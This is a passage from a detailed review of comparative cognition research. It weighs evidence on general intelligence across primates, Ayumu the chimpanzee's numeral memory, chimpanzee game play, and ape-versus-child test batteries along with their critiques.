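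In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues tested self-control in 567 animals of 36 species, using two tasks described in *The comparative science of "self-control"*. In one, an animal repeatedly found food in the same place, then watched someone move it, and had to resist searching the old place. In the other, it learned to reach into the side of an opaque tube for food, then had to do the same with a transparent tube instead of bumping into the front. Testing one ability cannot reveal a general factor, but Burkart and colleagues compared each species' self-control score with its θ from the earlier experiments and found that one accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in the other.

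The evidence is weaker when researchers give the same tasks to individuals of several species and analyse them together. *A Modular Mind?* (Amici and colleagues, 2012) reports no general factor in a study of 99 apes and monkeys of seven species, using 17 tasks. It also cites a comparison of long-tailed macaques with olive baboons in which the differences lay in particular kinds of task. Burkart and colleagues suggest that individual scores are noisy, and that when species differ little in general ability, their particular strengths can hide that difference, much as in the two invented species above. This is possible, but three of the seven species were monkeys, which as a group had done clearly worse than great apes in Deaner and colleagues' data, so one would expect some general difference to show.

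### Brain size

Species that rank high on G tend to have big brains. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* cites a 2007 study by Deaner and others in which absolute brain size predicted cognitive ability across non-human primates better than the encephalization quotient, which is an animal's brain mass divided by the mass expected for its body size. Capuchin monkeys, for instance, have higher quotients than gorillas but do worse on cognitive tests. Biologists had expected relative size to matter more, since a large body needs a large brain to run it.

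Neither absolute brain size nor the encephalization quotient works as a scale of intelligence for all animals. An elephant's brain weighs 4.5 to 5 kg, three or four times as much as a human's, according to *The elephant brain in numbers*, so ranking by absolute size would put elephants above humans. Humans have the highest encephalization quotient, at 7 or 8, but the African elephant's is only 1.3, about the same as a camel's. Among primates, humans come first on both measures, with brains about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. This is a reason to expect humans to rank above apes on G, if the trend among other primates extends to humans.

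The trend may not hold far outside the primates. *Self-control has a social role in primates*, a 2025 study that revisited MacLean's two tasks, found that only monkeys and apes had scored above chance on the moved-food task. MacLean and colleagues had found a clear relation between self-control and brain size among monkeys and apes but none among the other mammals. Some birds do as well on the tube task as primates with far larger brains, according to *Bird brains* (Chappell, 2016). Even among primates, it is hard to say what brain size contributes, because body size accounts for more than 90% of the differences in brain size, according to *Whatever you want*. Larger primates also tend to live longer and grow up more slowly, which gives them more time to learn.

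### Macphail's hypothesis and other objections

Macphail hypothesized that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence, and would have looked for other causes of these results. An animal may fail a test because it is frightened or not hungry, cannot see the objects well, or lacks suitable hands, and Macphail held that experimenters had not ruled out such explanations.

Researchers have mistaken a difference in attention for a difference in ability. Female marmosets and tamarins seemed to solve problems better than males, but males spend more time watching for danger. When experimenters accounted for whether a male was paying attention to the test, the difference disappeared. The design of a test can also affect how hard an animal tries. A monkey that has to remember which of two cups hides food can guess and still eat half the time, so it may not bother to remember. With more cups,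 guessing finds food less often, and the same monkey tries harder.

Deaner and colleagues reply that poor eyesight or clumsy hands might distort the results of one kind of test, but are unlikely to produce the same ranking of genera across many kinds. They also chose primates partly because most of them rely on sight and are good with their hands. The reply is weaker for temperament, because a calm and curious species might do better at almost any task a human experimenter set. Burkart and colleagues note that apes which readily approached strangers and new objects did better on physical tasks. Reversal learning provides a better answer. The test proper begins only after an animal has learned the first choice, so by then it can evidently see the options and wants the reward. Reversal learning was also the task most closely associated with θ. Macphail's hypothesis is probably wrong for primates,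 although this evidence does not settle the matter for vertebrates in general.

The choice of tasks is harder to deal with. A battery of only mazes would yield a factor that reflected skill at navigation, however general it looked. If researchers draw most of their tasks from the study of human thinking, as Barton and Barrett complain, the animals most closely related to humans may have an advantage across the whole battery.

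Shared ancestry can also make the evidence look more plentiful than it is. If the common ancestor of the great apes evolved a good memory for one reason and skill with tools for another, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans would all inherit both. The data would then contain three examples of the abilities going together, but only one independent case. Reader and colleagues ran analyses that allow for the family tree, whereas Deaner and colleagues' model has no term for it.

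In reply to Burkart and colleagues' review, some researchers questioned whether G is a feature of animals at all. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, call general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". Arden and Zietsch (2017), in *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, also have doubts about ranking species by cognitive ability. An abstraction can still provide a useful ranking, as a decathlon total does, so this objection does little to weaken premise 1. It is more serious for premise 3, which says that humans dominate apes because they rank higher. A high decathlon total doesn't cause an athlete to jump far. If G is likewise only a summary, the causes of human dominance must lie in the abilities it summarises.

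### Where humans would stand

G gives a rough order of non-human primates, with great apes first, on the learning and problem-solving tasks tried so far. It gives much less information about how far apart they are. Deaner and colleagues started from rankings, which show only order, and turned them into a numerical scale by assuming that general ability is normally distributed. Nothing in their results therefore corresponds to the long gap between the chimpanzee and the village idiot on Yudkowsky's line.

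Deaner and colleagues, Reader and colleagues, and MacLean and colleagues all compared only non-human animals, so their data cannot show where humans would fall on G. Placing humans at the top means extrapolating beyond the great apes from brain size and common knowledge of human achievements. Humans may well belong there, but a single factor would not lead one to expect the results of a 2007 study that gave apes and small children the same battery of tasks. The children did much better than chimpanzees on the social tasks and about as well on the physical ones.

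## Chimpanzees and humans on working-memory tasks and simple games

Ayumu, a chimpanzee born in 2000 at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute, is the best-known example of an ape beating people at a mental task. People usually interpret his performance as Live Science did in its headline, *Chimps Have Better Short-term Memory Than Humans*. If the headline is right, humans are not superior to chimpanzees on every dimension of intelligence.

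### The numeral experiments

The headline comes from *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, a two-page report by Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007). They tested six chimpanzees, three mothers and the child of each. Ai, Ayumu's mother, was the first chimpanzee to label sets of objects with Arabic numerals, but the other five had never worked with numerals. In 2004, when the children were four, the researchers began teaching all the chimpanzees the order from 1 to 9. Numerals appeared at random places on a touchscreen, and the chimpanzee had to touch them in ascending order. All five beginners learned to do this and could then order sequences with gaps, such as 2-3-5-8-9, without further training.

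The masking task followed about a year later. As soon as the chimpanzee touched the lowest numeral, white squares covered the rest, so it had to remember where each one had been. Touching the numerals at random would give the right order once in 120 attempts with five numerals and once in 362,880 with nine. The three young chimpanzees generally did better than the mothers, and Ayumu did best. People were slower to respond than any of the young chimpanzees.

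In the masking task, players can study the screen for as long as they like before the first touch. Inoue and Matsuzawa therefore devised a second test, in which five numerals appeared for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds and then turned into white squares. The shortest duration is about the time between eye movements, too short for anyone to look around the screen. Ayumu, the best of the young chimpanzees, and Ai, the best of the mothers, each did ten sessions of 50 trials. Nine university students each did one session.

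At 650 milliseconds, the students and Ayumu both got about 80% of trials right. At 210 milliseconds, the students fell to about 40%, according to Science News Explores' *Primate memory showdown*, while Ayumu stayed at about 79%. He was significantly better than the students at the two shorter durations. Ai scored below the students' average and, like them, got worse as the time shortened.

Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better working memory for numerals than human adults. But they gave the timed test to only one young chimpanzee, Ayumu, whom they chose because he was the best of three. A significance test can therefore show that Ayumu's scores differ from those of the human students tested, but not that young chimpanzees' scores do in general.

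### The effect of practice

Ayumu had also had far more practice than the students. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) found that two people matched his accuracy after practising the timed task. In 2010 Cook and Wilson reported that two university students, after enough practice, substantially outperformed him.

Ayumu's accuracy was almost the same at every duration from the first session, so he did not learn the skill during the ten test sessions. He could have learned it earlier, though, because the masking task trains the same skill without a time limit. He practised in four sessions a day, five or six days a week, according to the science blog Cogsci.nl, which cites the supplementary data. Matsuzawa was dismayed that scientists had trained people to beat a chimpanzee, telling a journalist, "Really, I cannot believe this" (New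 Hampshire Public Radio, 2014). But comparing what the two species can do requires that the people practise too.

Ben Pridmore, a memory champion then ranked second in the world, did no better than the students had. He could memorise a pack of cards in 30 seconds, but he scored far below Ayumu in a British television test, according to Neuroanthropology's *Chimps with Photographic Memories* (2008). Thirty seconds for a pack allows more than half a second per card, whereas the numerals in the test vanish almost at once. His defeat suggests that skill at one kind of memorising carries over poorly to another. It gives little reason to think that people can't learn this one.

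Two trained people's success shows that humans can do the task, but not how many could. For *The Chimp Challenge*, Roberts and Quillinan turned the task into an online game and recorded about 16,500 trials by some 170 players. With five numerals shown for 210 milliseconds or less, 66 of the players averaged within 5% of Ayumu's score. Their version was easier than his because it always used consecutive numerals starting from 1, so a player who had located four of the five could work out the last. Almost all players failed at longer sequences. Of 2,347 attempts at nine numerals, 75 succeeded, and the best player at that length got 18% right. Roberts and Quillinan cite a report of chimpanzees reaching 80% with eight numerals, and conclude that humans still perform worse than chimpanzees.

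Ayumu's record on the original masking task may also still stand. At the age of five and a half, he could order nine numerals with over 80% accuracy after seeing them for an average of 670 milliseconds. According to *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions* (Martin, Bhui and colleagues, 2014), people had not yet matched that combination of speed and accuracy, although trained people could match him on the easier timed task. Nobody in the online game had trained as much as he had. The most persistent player completed 3,382 trials, which Ayumu would have completed in about 17 days at four sessions of 50 trials a day. The nine-numeral task is therefore the best remaining candidate for one on which a chimpanzee beats all humans, but practice may explain his advantage.

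Some of his advantage might come from seeing rather than remembering. Eye-tracking studies cited by Roberts and Quillinan found that chimpanzees look at each point more briefly than people do and take in more points per second. People in the online game touched the first of nine numerals correctly about 80% of the time and then went wrong, which suggests that they could recognise the numerals but quickly lost track of where the numerals were.

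### How typical Ayumu is

The same six chimpanzees later learned the numerals up to 19. *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* (Muramatsu and Matsuzawa, 2023) reports each one's results from March 2014, when the young ones were 13. The table gives the percentage of correct trials with five non-consecutive numerals, from one session of 50 trials per condition.

| Chimpanzee | 1 to 9, visible | 1 to 9, masked | 1 to 19, visible | 1 to 19, masked |
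|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ayumu (Ai's son) | 94 | 86 | 84 | 8 |
| Pal (Pan's daughter) | 90 | 66 | 50 | 26 |
| Cleo (Chloe's daughter) | 78 | 58 | 36 | 16 |
| Ai | 92 | 54 | 52 | 14 |
| Chloe | 92 | 36 | 36 | 18 |
| Pan | 88 | 8 | 36 | 16 |

With single-digit numerals, covering the screen lowered Ayumu's score by 8 points and Pan's by 80. All six chimpanzees knew the order of the numerals well, so most of the spread in the second column comes from memory. That spread is hard to reconcile with Matsuzawa's remark in Live Science that all six chimpanzees tested could rapidly remember nine digits, although the mothers were older by the time of this test.

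Ayumu's skill at remembering numerals also did not extend to the longer series. He was easily the best at ordering five numerals between 1 and 19 while he could see them, but the worst once they were masked. Muramatsu and Matsuzawa note that the chimpanzees found two-digit numerals hard even without a memory load, but that explains little of Ayumu's fall from 84% to 8%. Nobody tested humans on the masked version, so there is no human score to compare with his.

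Six people took a version of the task with four visible numerals. The chimpanzees first touched the screen after about 700 milliseconds and the people after about 1,000. The people slowed down when the numerals got harder, and they made fewer mistakes than the chimpanzees. One person took five or six seconds on each trial and made no mistakes. Muramatsu and Matsuzawa infer that chimpanzees put speed before accuracy, though years of daily touchscreen work may also have made these chimpanzees quick.

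### Boxes and cards

Remembering briefly shown numerals is only a small part of working memory, which also involves updating what one holds in mind. In *Chimpanzees flexibly update working memory contents and show susceptibility to distraction* (2019), Völter, Mundry and colleagues tested this updating with a search for food. Thirteen zoo chimpanzees watched an experimenter hide food in a row of boxes and then chose one box at a time. The emptied box went back in its place, and a screen hid the row for 15 seconds before the next choice. To avoid choosing an empty box, a chimpanzee had to remember which ones it had already emptied.

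Nine of the chimpanzees did the task again nine or ten months later, and the researchers compared them with simulated searchers that remembered a fixed number of choices. One chimpanzee, Kofi, searching ten boxes, beat a simulation that remembered seven choices. Of the others, one beat a simulation that remembered four, one beat a simulation that remembered two, and four beat a simulation that remembered one. The remaining two did better than chance. The chimpanzees did worse when they had to do a second search at the same time, much as people forget a phone number when someone talks to them.

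Writing in The Conversation, one of the researchers compares the chimpanzees' performance with that of seven-year-old children, and says they differed most clearly from humans in strategy. People usually search along the row, or always in the same order, so they need to remember only their last choice. Even the best chimpanzees did not do this. A person could therefore get a perfect score while holding much less in mind than Kofi did, so the number of boxes found is a poor measure for comparing memory capacity across species.

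Read, Manrique and Walker (2021), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, reach a much lower estimate from some of the same evidence. They put a chimpanzee's working-memory capacity at 2±1 items, compared with the psychologist George Miller's 7±2 for adult humans, and regard growth in working memory as a basis of distinctively human reasoning. Read first proposed the chimpanzee figure in 2008 from differences in how well chimpanzees crack nuts. In the review, he and his colleagues argue that the numeral and box experiments fit it too, and they place chimpanzees level with children of about four or five.

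For most of the nine chimpanzees, 2±1 fits the box results well, but it doesn't fit Kofi, whose score is in the human range. The psychologist Nelson Cowan estimates that people can hold only about four items in the focus of attention, and that they reach seven by using memory strategies. If chimpanzees use few such strategies, two against four is a fairer comparison of raw capacity than two against seven. Ayumu's five numerals look like another exception, unless he kept the whole screen in mind as a single image. Inoue and Matsuzawa compare his ability to eidetic imagery, a detailed and lasting visual impression that some children have and most lose as they grow up.

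People do far better than chimpanzees at the card game Concentration, in which players turn over two cards at a time and look for matching pictures. In *A Species Difference in Visuospatial Working Memory*, Washburn, Gulledge and colleagues (2007) ran a computer version with 28 students, three chimpanzees, two orangutans and six rhesus monkeys. With four pairs, the students made an average of 1.5 errors per game and the chimpanzees 10.2, compared with 12 expected from random choices. Lack of practice cannot easily explain this, since each participant played at least 250 games. Players must remember which picture is where, and the game depends on spatial memory as much as Ayumu's task does. Chimpanzees therefore don't have better working memory than humans in general, and the Live Science headline is wrong. Inoue and Matsuzawa found that one highly trained young chimpanzee recalled the positions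 of briefly shown numerals better than untrained students.

### Games of matching and mismatching

A good memory for patterns might help an animal outguess a rival. Martin and colleagues had mother and child chimpanzees play each other on linked touchscreens. Each player chose left or right. The Matcher won food if the choices were the same, and the Mismatcher won if they differed.

The researchers compared the choices with the game's Nash equilibrium, a pattern of play in which neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. If matching on the left gives the Matcher a reward of 3, matching on the right gives 1, and the Mismatcher chooses right with probability q, the Matcher can expect 3(1 − q) from choosing left and q from choosing right. These must be equal in equilibrium, because otherwise the Matcher would always pick the better side and the Mismatcher could exploit that. Setting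 them equal gives q = 0.75. Changing the Matcher's rewards therefore changes what the *Mismatcher* should do. The Matcher should keep choosing each side half the time, because the Mismatcher's rewards are the same on both sides.

In three games with different rewards, the Mismatchers would have chosen right 50%, 75% and 80% of the time at equilibrium. They actually chose right 50%, 73% and 79% of the time. Two groups of people, one in Japan and one in Bossou, Guinea, played only the third game. Their choices differed from equilibrium by 0.135 on average, compared with 0.020 for the chimpanzees. The chimpanzees played many more rounds, but they were still closer to equilibrium when the researchers counted only their first 400, the number the people played.

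The groups also differed in other ways. The chimpanzees were relatives and the people were strangers, although one would expect relatives to compete less and so end up further from equilibrium. The Japanese players had no money at stake, but the players in Bossou had a lot at stake and played in much the same way. The chimpanzees also had long experience with touchscreens. Martin and colleagues found that the chimpanzees adjusted more than people did to an opponent's recent choices, but they excluded from that analysis the quarter of chimpanzee sessions with an extreme preference for one side. They call their conclusion tentative and want more closely matched experiments.

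Even if the difference is real, playing close to equilibrium doesn't necessarily mean playing well. A Matcher who tossed a coin would match the prediction exactly. A Mismatcher could reach 75% by trial and error, since choosing the other side wins more often when the opponent is drawn to the side with the larger reward. Against a predictable opponent, a player wins most by departing from equilibrium to exploit the pattern. No chimpanzee played a person, so the experiment does not show which would have won.

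### The trade-off hypothesis

Matsuzawa explains both results by a trade-off. He proposes that the ancestors of humans lost some of their capacity for quick, detailed visual memory as their brains made room for language, and that chimpanzees kept it because they need it, perhaps to track several attackers in a fight with another group. Martin and colleagues extend the idea to games, since competition matters more in chimpanzee society and large-scale cooperation more among humans.

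The evidence for this is indirect. Chimpanzees' faster eye movements fit it if people look at things longer because they are also interpreting them. Eidetic imagery declines with age, which fits if children lose it as their language grows, but many other things change with age too. Ai, who had learned symbols for objects and colours, did worse than her son, who had not. Age is a better explanation for this than symbol training, because Chloe and Pan had no such training and did worse than Ai on the masked single-digit task.

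Roberts and Quillinan tested one version of the idea, that the meanings of numerals interfere with people's performance. If they do, people should do better with symbols that mean less to them. Instead, players of the online game got about 10% fewer right with colours, letters, arrows and arbitrary shapes, and no player did significantly better with any of these than with numerals. This result doesn't support the hypothesis, but it is only weak evidence against it, because people know numerals much better than arbitrary shapes.

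The card game raises a bigger problem for the idea that language displaced visual memory. When students had to keep repeating "the" while they played, which stopped them from naming the pictures to themselves, their errors with six pairs rose from 9.0 to 17.6. They also made more errors with dot patterns that were hard to name. The chimpanzees had spent years learning a keyboard of symbols, and their errors with four pairs fell from 10.2 to 6.5 when the cards showed those symbols. Washburn and colleagues conclude that language helps to link what one saw with where one saw it. Language might still have displaced some other visual skill, such as taking in a whole screen at a glance. But humans would then have lost one part of visual memory while gaining in another, and they did much better than the chimpanzees on the card game.

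Comparing only two species also cannot show that humans lost anything. If chimpanzees are better at remembering briefly shown numerals, their ancestors may have improved after the two lines split. Results from gorillas and orangutans on the same task would help to show whether humans got worse or chimpanzees got better. And if ordinary students can reach Ayumu's level with practice, humans cannot have lost the ability to remember five numerals at a glance, though it may have become harder for them.

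### One task and a whole ability

Whether Ayumu is an exception to human superiority depends on how finely one divides abilities. If recalling nine numerals after a brief look counts as a separate ability, he may be ahead of every person tested so far. If it is one small part of working memory, people would probably have the higher composite score, because they do much better at the card game and use better strategies with the boxes. Dividing abilities more finely makes it easier to find a task on which humans lose, but that task then matters less to a claim about intelligence as a whole.

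A fair test would give groups of young chimpanzees and children the same training on the masking task for the same length of time, starting at the same age. None of these experiments did that. Until one does, Ayumu's scores are a reason to doubt that humans are superior to chimpanzees on every dimension, but they do not show that chimpanzees as a species are better at anything.

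## Ape and child comparisons on physical and social tasks

Ayumu's record concerns one narrow skill. Comparing humans and apes more generally requires giving many different tasks, in the same form, to large numbers of both. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, came closer to this than anyone had before. They tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half on 16 tasks. The children had been talking for about a year and were several years away from starting school.

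### Two rival predictions

Herrmann and colleagues wanted to know what humans' extra brain tissue is for. According to the general intelligence hypothesis, a bigger brain improves every kind of thinking, including memory, learning, inference and planning. If so, children should outperform apes by about the same amount on physical and social tasks.

According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which Herrmann and colleagues favoured, humans evolved special social skills for learning from other people, communicating with them and working out what they want and know. These skills appear early in childhood. Children use them to pick up language, counting, tool use and everything else the adults around them can do, which eventually makes them far more capable than any ape. On this view, a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human abilities. If this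 is right, there should be an age at which children are about level with apes on physical tasks but already well ahead on social ones.

The general intelligence hypothesis is stricter than the single-scale view. One quantity could rank all minds without producing equal gaps on every task, because some tasks may depend on it much more than others. Uneven gaps would therefore count against the hypothesis without refuting the single-scale view.

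### The Primate Cognition Test Battery

The 16 tasks make up the Primate Cognition Test Battery. Its design follows a theory by Michael Tomasello and Josep Call, two members of the team, who hold that primates evolved physical cognition mainly to find food, and social cognition to compete and cooperate within their groups. The ten physical tasks fall into scales for space, quantities and causality. The six social tasks fall into scales for social learning, communication and "theory of mind", the understanding of what others want, see or know.

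In most tasks an experimenter sat behind a table, and the ape or child chose a cup or plate by putting a finger through a hole in a window or mesh panel. The chimpanzees lived in sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo and were 3 to 21 years old, with an average age of 10. The orangutans, aged 3 to 10, lived at a care centre in Indonesia. None of the apes or children had seen the tasks before. The full set of tasks took each ape or child three to five hours over several days.

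The table shows the proportion of correct responses on 13 of the tasks. Children and chimpanzees did not clearly differ on the other three: remembering where food is, following it as a tray rotates, and choosing the larger of two amounts.

| Task | What the ape or child has to do | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | Work out where a reward went after it moved out of sight | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
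| Transposition | Keep track of a cup with a reward as cups swap places | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Addition | Choose the larger amount after the experimenter adds to one | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Noise | Use the rattle of a shaken cup to find the reward | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Shape | Choose the board or cloth with a bump in it | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Tool use | Pull in a reward with a stick | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
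| Tool properties | Choose a tool that works over one that does not | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Social learning | Open a tube in the way a person has just shown | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Comprehension | Use a person's look, point or marker to find a reward | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Pointing | Show a person which cup holds the reward | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Attentional state | Take account of where a person is looking when asking for food | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
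| Gaze following | Look where a person is looking | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Intentions | Choose the cup that a person has tried and failed to open | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Children and chimpanzees both averaged 0.68 on the physical tasks, and orangutans averaged 0.59. On the social tasks the children averaged 0.74, the chimpanzees 0.36 and the orangutans 0.33. The cultural intelligence hypothesis predicted this pattern.

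### How the grouping of tasks affects the ranking

If the tasks are grouped into two abilities, the children were level with the chimpanzees on physical ability and ahead on social ability, so they meet the definition of superior on every dimension. Neither species meets it when the 16 tasks are compared separately. The children did significantly better on nine tasks and the chimpanzees on three (transposition, addition and tool use), with no clear difference on the remaining four. With the six scales, the result depends on whether tiny differences count, since the chimpanzees led by 0.01 on both quantities and causality.

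How the tasks are grouped also changes the size of the gap. The social scores of 0.74 and 0.36 are averages of the three scales. The social learning scale contains a single task, which therefore makes up a third of the social score, while each of the three communication tasks makes up a ninth. The social learning task also shows by far the largest difference between the species. Weighting all six social tasks equally reduces the gap from 0.38 to 0.28.

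| What goes into the average | Children | Chimpanzees | Children's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social, three scales | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Social, six tasks | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Social, without the social learning task | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Physical, ten tasks | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Physical, without tool use | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| Both domains, half the weight each | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
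| All 16 tasks | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.10 |

Children lead on social tasks however one averages the scores. Their equality with apes on physical tasks is less robust because it depends on the tool-use test, which was a single attempt to pull in a reward with a stick. Without that test, the children are slightly ahead.

If the other 15 tasks are weighted equally, tool use would need more than 22% of the total weight for chimpanzees to outscore children on the whole battery. It has about 6% when all 16 tasks are weighted equally. Few people would give one stick task more than 22%, so the children's higher composite score does not depend on a precise choice of weights.

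Guessing complicates comparisons between the physical and social domains. If a child knows which of two cups holds the reward on 70% of trials and guesses on the rest, the child will be right 85% of the time. A chimpanzee that knows on 22% of trials and guesses on the rest will be right 61% of the time. Children and chimpanzees actually scored 85% and 61% on the noise task, so a 24-point gap in scores could reflect a 48-point gap in knowledge. Guessing could succeed on nine of the ten physical tasks but on only two of the six social ones. Differences in physical ability, in either direction, may therefore be larger relative to the social differences than the scores suggest.

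### Hidden causes

Herrmann and colleagues themselves suggested another interpretation, that what distinguishes humans may be an ability to understand hidden causes of all kinds, including other people's goals and beliefs. The children did better than the apes on all three causality tasks that required a judgement before acting (noise, shape and tool properties). A rattle or a bump is a sign of something out of sight, much as a person's behaviour is a sign of a goal or belief. Herrmann and colleagues thought it plausible that this ability evolved for understanding people and only later extended to objects, but their scores cannot show which came first.

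On this interpretation, the important division is whether a task requires thinking about hidden causes, not whether it is physical or social, and the equal averages on physical tasks hide a real human advantage. This fits the results for noise and intentions well. It fits social learning, where the children's lead was largest, less well, because a child can copy the way someone opens a tube without thinking about hidden causes.

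### Whether the tests were fair to apes

A few months later, de Waal et al. (2008) objected in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes* that only the children were tested by a member of their own species. This might make little difference when the task is to find food under a cup, but it could matter a great deal when the task is to read the tester's behaviour. The children also sat on or beside a parent and received spoken instructions, while the apes were alone and confined. A parent might unintentionally give the answer away, as the owner of the horse Clever Hans did when the horse seemed to do arithmetic. Apes that watch other apes, or people they have bonded with, can learn from them accurately enough to pass techniques from group to group.

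Herrmann and colleagues replied in the same issue that most of these complaints apply equally to physical and social tasks, so they cannot explain why apes fell behind only on the social ones. The tester's species could explain the gap, but where possible the team had chosen social tasks on which earlier studies had found no substantial difference between human and ape partners. Only one experiment had directly compared human and ape demonstrators of a technique, and it also found no difference. The children were also shyer than the apes with unfamiliar people and objects, and shyness did not predict social scores in any of the species.

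The reply is a good answer to the idea that the apes were just uneasy. It is a weaker answer to the concern that they couldn't read the tester, because an ape might be relaxed with a person and still find human gestures hard to interpret. Spoken instructions and a parent's presence might also help children more on social tasks than on physical ones. A single experiment that found no difference between demonstrators is weak support for the largest gap between children and apes in the battery.

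In the same reply, Herrmann and colleagues accept that apes are skilled at learning from others. They say they found that children more often prefer to follow the exact method they have seen, while apes often prefer to solve the problem their own way. An ape that watched the demonstration and then got the food out by a different method would therefore have failed, so the chimpanzees' score of 0.10 does not mean that they fail to learn from others nine times out of ten. A strong tendency to copy methods exactly might still be very important for human culture.

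### Rearing

In *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) make a broader criticism, about the apes' upbringing. They compare research of this kind with the intelligence tests that psychologists gave to American military recruits a century ago. Immigrants who had lived longer in the United States scored higher, and the psychologist Carl Brigham concluded that newer arrivals came from less intelligent peoples. He ignored the obvious explanation that earlier arrivals knew more English and were more familiar with American customs, though he later withdrew his conclusion. Leavens and colleagues think researchers make the same mistake when they compare apes from institutions with children from European homes, who have seen people point at things every day.

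They list five ways in which such studies treat the two groups differently: test setting, earlier experience with similar tasks, recruitment, procedure and age. They say the 2007 study has all five faults. The criticism of the setting is partly unfair, because the children also faced the tester through a Plexiglas window, although they were not in a cage. The criticism about experience is stronger. In an earlier study of whether apes could use a pointing gesture to find hidden objects, the apes on average did worse than children, but the orangutan Chantek and the chimpanzee Erika, whom people had raised in a human environment, did about as well as the children.

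Two animals are a small sample, but Russell, Lyn and Schaeffer (2011), in *The Role of Socio-Communicative Rearing Environments*, found a similar result on a range of social and physical tasks. Apes raised with rich human communication did better than apes from standard zoo or laboratory conditions, especially at communicating. The scores of the apes raised with rich communication were very similar to published scores for children aged two and a half. Upbringing also seems to matter among apes not raised as family members by people. *Emotional engagements predict and enhance social cognition in young chimpanzees* reports that two groups of nursery-raised chimpanzees differed significantly in joint attention and cooperation.

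Tomasello and Call (2008) defended experiments on captive apes against similar criticism from Christophe Boesch, one of the four primatologists who had objected to the 2007 study. They said there was no evidence that captive apes have fewer cognitive skills than wild ones, and some evidence, especially from apes raised by humans, that they have more. They also knew of no evidence that very young Western middle-class children differ from other children in basic cognitive abilities. The evidence on apes answers the worry that captivity makes them look less capable than they are. But if growing up among people improves an ape's skills, it may also explain some of the children's lead over sanctuary apes.

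The 2007 study therefore shows how typical children compare with typical sanctuary apes, but it does not separate the effects of species and upbringing. This may not matter much for premise 2, since nearly all humans and very few apes grow up among humans. It matters more for premise 3, because if an ape's abilities improve so much in a human home, the surroundings that humans create for their young may explain part of what people attribute to a better brain.

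### Children and apes of the same age

Age also complicates the comparison, because the children were two and a half and at the start of a long development, while many of the chimpanzees were several times older and some were adults. Wobber et al. (2014), in *Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes*, compared 48 children aged two to four with 49 chimpanzees and bonobos of the same ages, using nine social and five physical tasks, many of them from the earlier battery.

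At two, the children were ahead on the social tasks and level with the apes on the physical ones, much as in 2007. At three they were ahead on both, and by four their lead had grown. The apes' scores did not improve significantly between two and four. Three extra tasks that measured attention and motivation showed no difference between children and apes, so boredom is unlikely to explain the apes' lower scores.

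Children therefore match apes on physical tasks only for a brief stage of childhood. Had Herrmann and colleagues tested four-year-olds against apes of the same age, the children would probably have led on both physical and social tasks, as the general intelligence hypothesis predicts. Age may also explain the chimpanzees' advantage in tool use. Children typically managed the stick task by the age of four, and apes only by about seven. Most of the chimpanzees who beat toddlers at it in 2007 were old enough to have mastered it, while the toddlers were still too young.

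Wobber et al. tested whether apes might catch up with children later, since apes are not weaned until about four and only then have to find all their own food. The study followed 44 apes, initially aged two to six, through three yearly rounds of testing. Between the first and last rounds, their scores rose by about 9% on the physical tasks and 6% on the social ones, compared with over 30% in both domains for children between two and four. Six adult apes that repeated the tests showed no significant improvement, so practice probably explains little of the younger apes' gains. Even at eight, the apes had not reached the pass mark on two social tasks: copying a demonstrated action, and completing an action they had seen someone try and fail to do. Children reached it by three on the first task and by two on the second.

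Supporters of the cultural intelligence hypothesis can accept all this. They hold that children's physical skills improve quickly after age two *because* their social skills let them learn from adults. Wobber et al. offer some evidence from the order in which children passed the tasks. In one social task, a person teasingly pulled a toy away, and the child passed by looking at the person's face. No child passed any of seven other tasks without also passing this one, whereas among the apes it preceded only one other task. But a child needed to look up only once in three attempts to pass. Children will pass an easy task before harder ones whether or not it helps with them, so the order does not show that social skills cause the later physical progress.

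The general intelligence hypothesis fits the children's widening lead on both physical and social tasks after age two, but it does not explain why the social lead came first. The cultural intelligence hypothesis predicted that order, but the link from early social skills to later physical ones is so far mostly an inference.

### The missing adults

Neither study gave the battery to human adults. Adults would presumably do very well on most of it, and because scores stop at 100%, the results would not show how far ahead of chimpanzees they are. Herrmann and colleagues left adults out for a good reason: they wanted to know what abilities humans have before culture changes them, and an adult's score would include the effects of decades of language, schooling and practice. *The Gap is Social* (Tomasello and Moll, 2010) develops this idea with a theory about humans' ability to share goals, and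 suggests that a child raised alone on a desert island would think much as apes do. On this view, testing adults would mostly measure the culture they had absorbed.

Comparing apes with two-year-olds is a sensible way to study where the human lead comes from, but premise 2 is about whether that lead exists. Adults decide what happens to the chimpanzees' forests. If humans match apes on physical tasks at age two but are far ahead as adults, then they outrank apes on both physical and social tasks by the time they have any power over apes. The lead could come from a general advantage that matures slowly, a social advantage that improves everything else, or some of both.

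### How stable an ape's scores are

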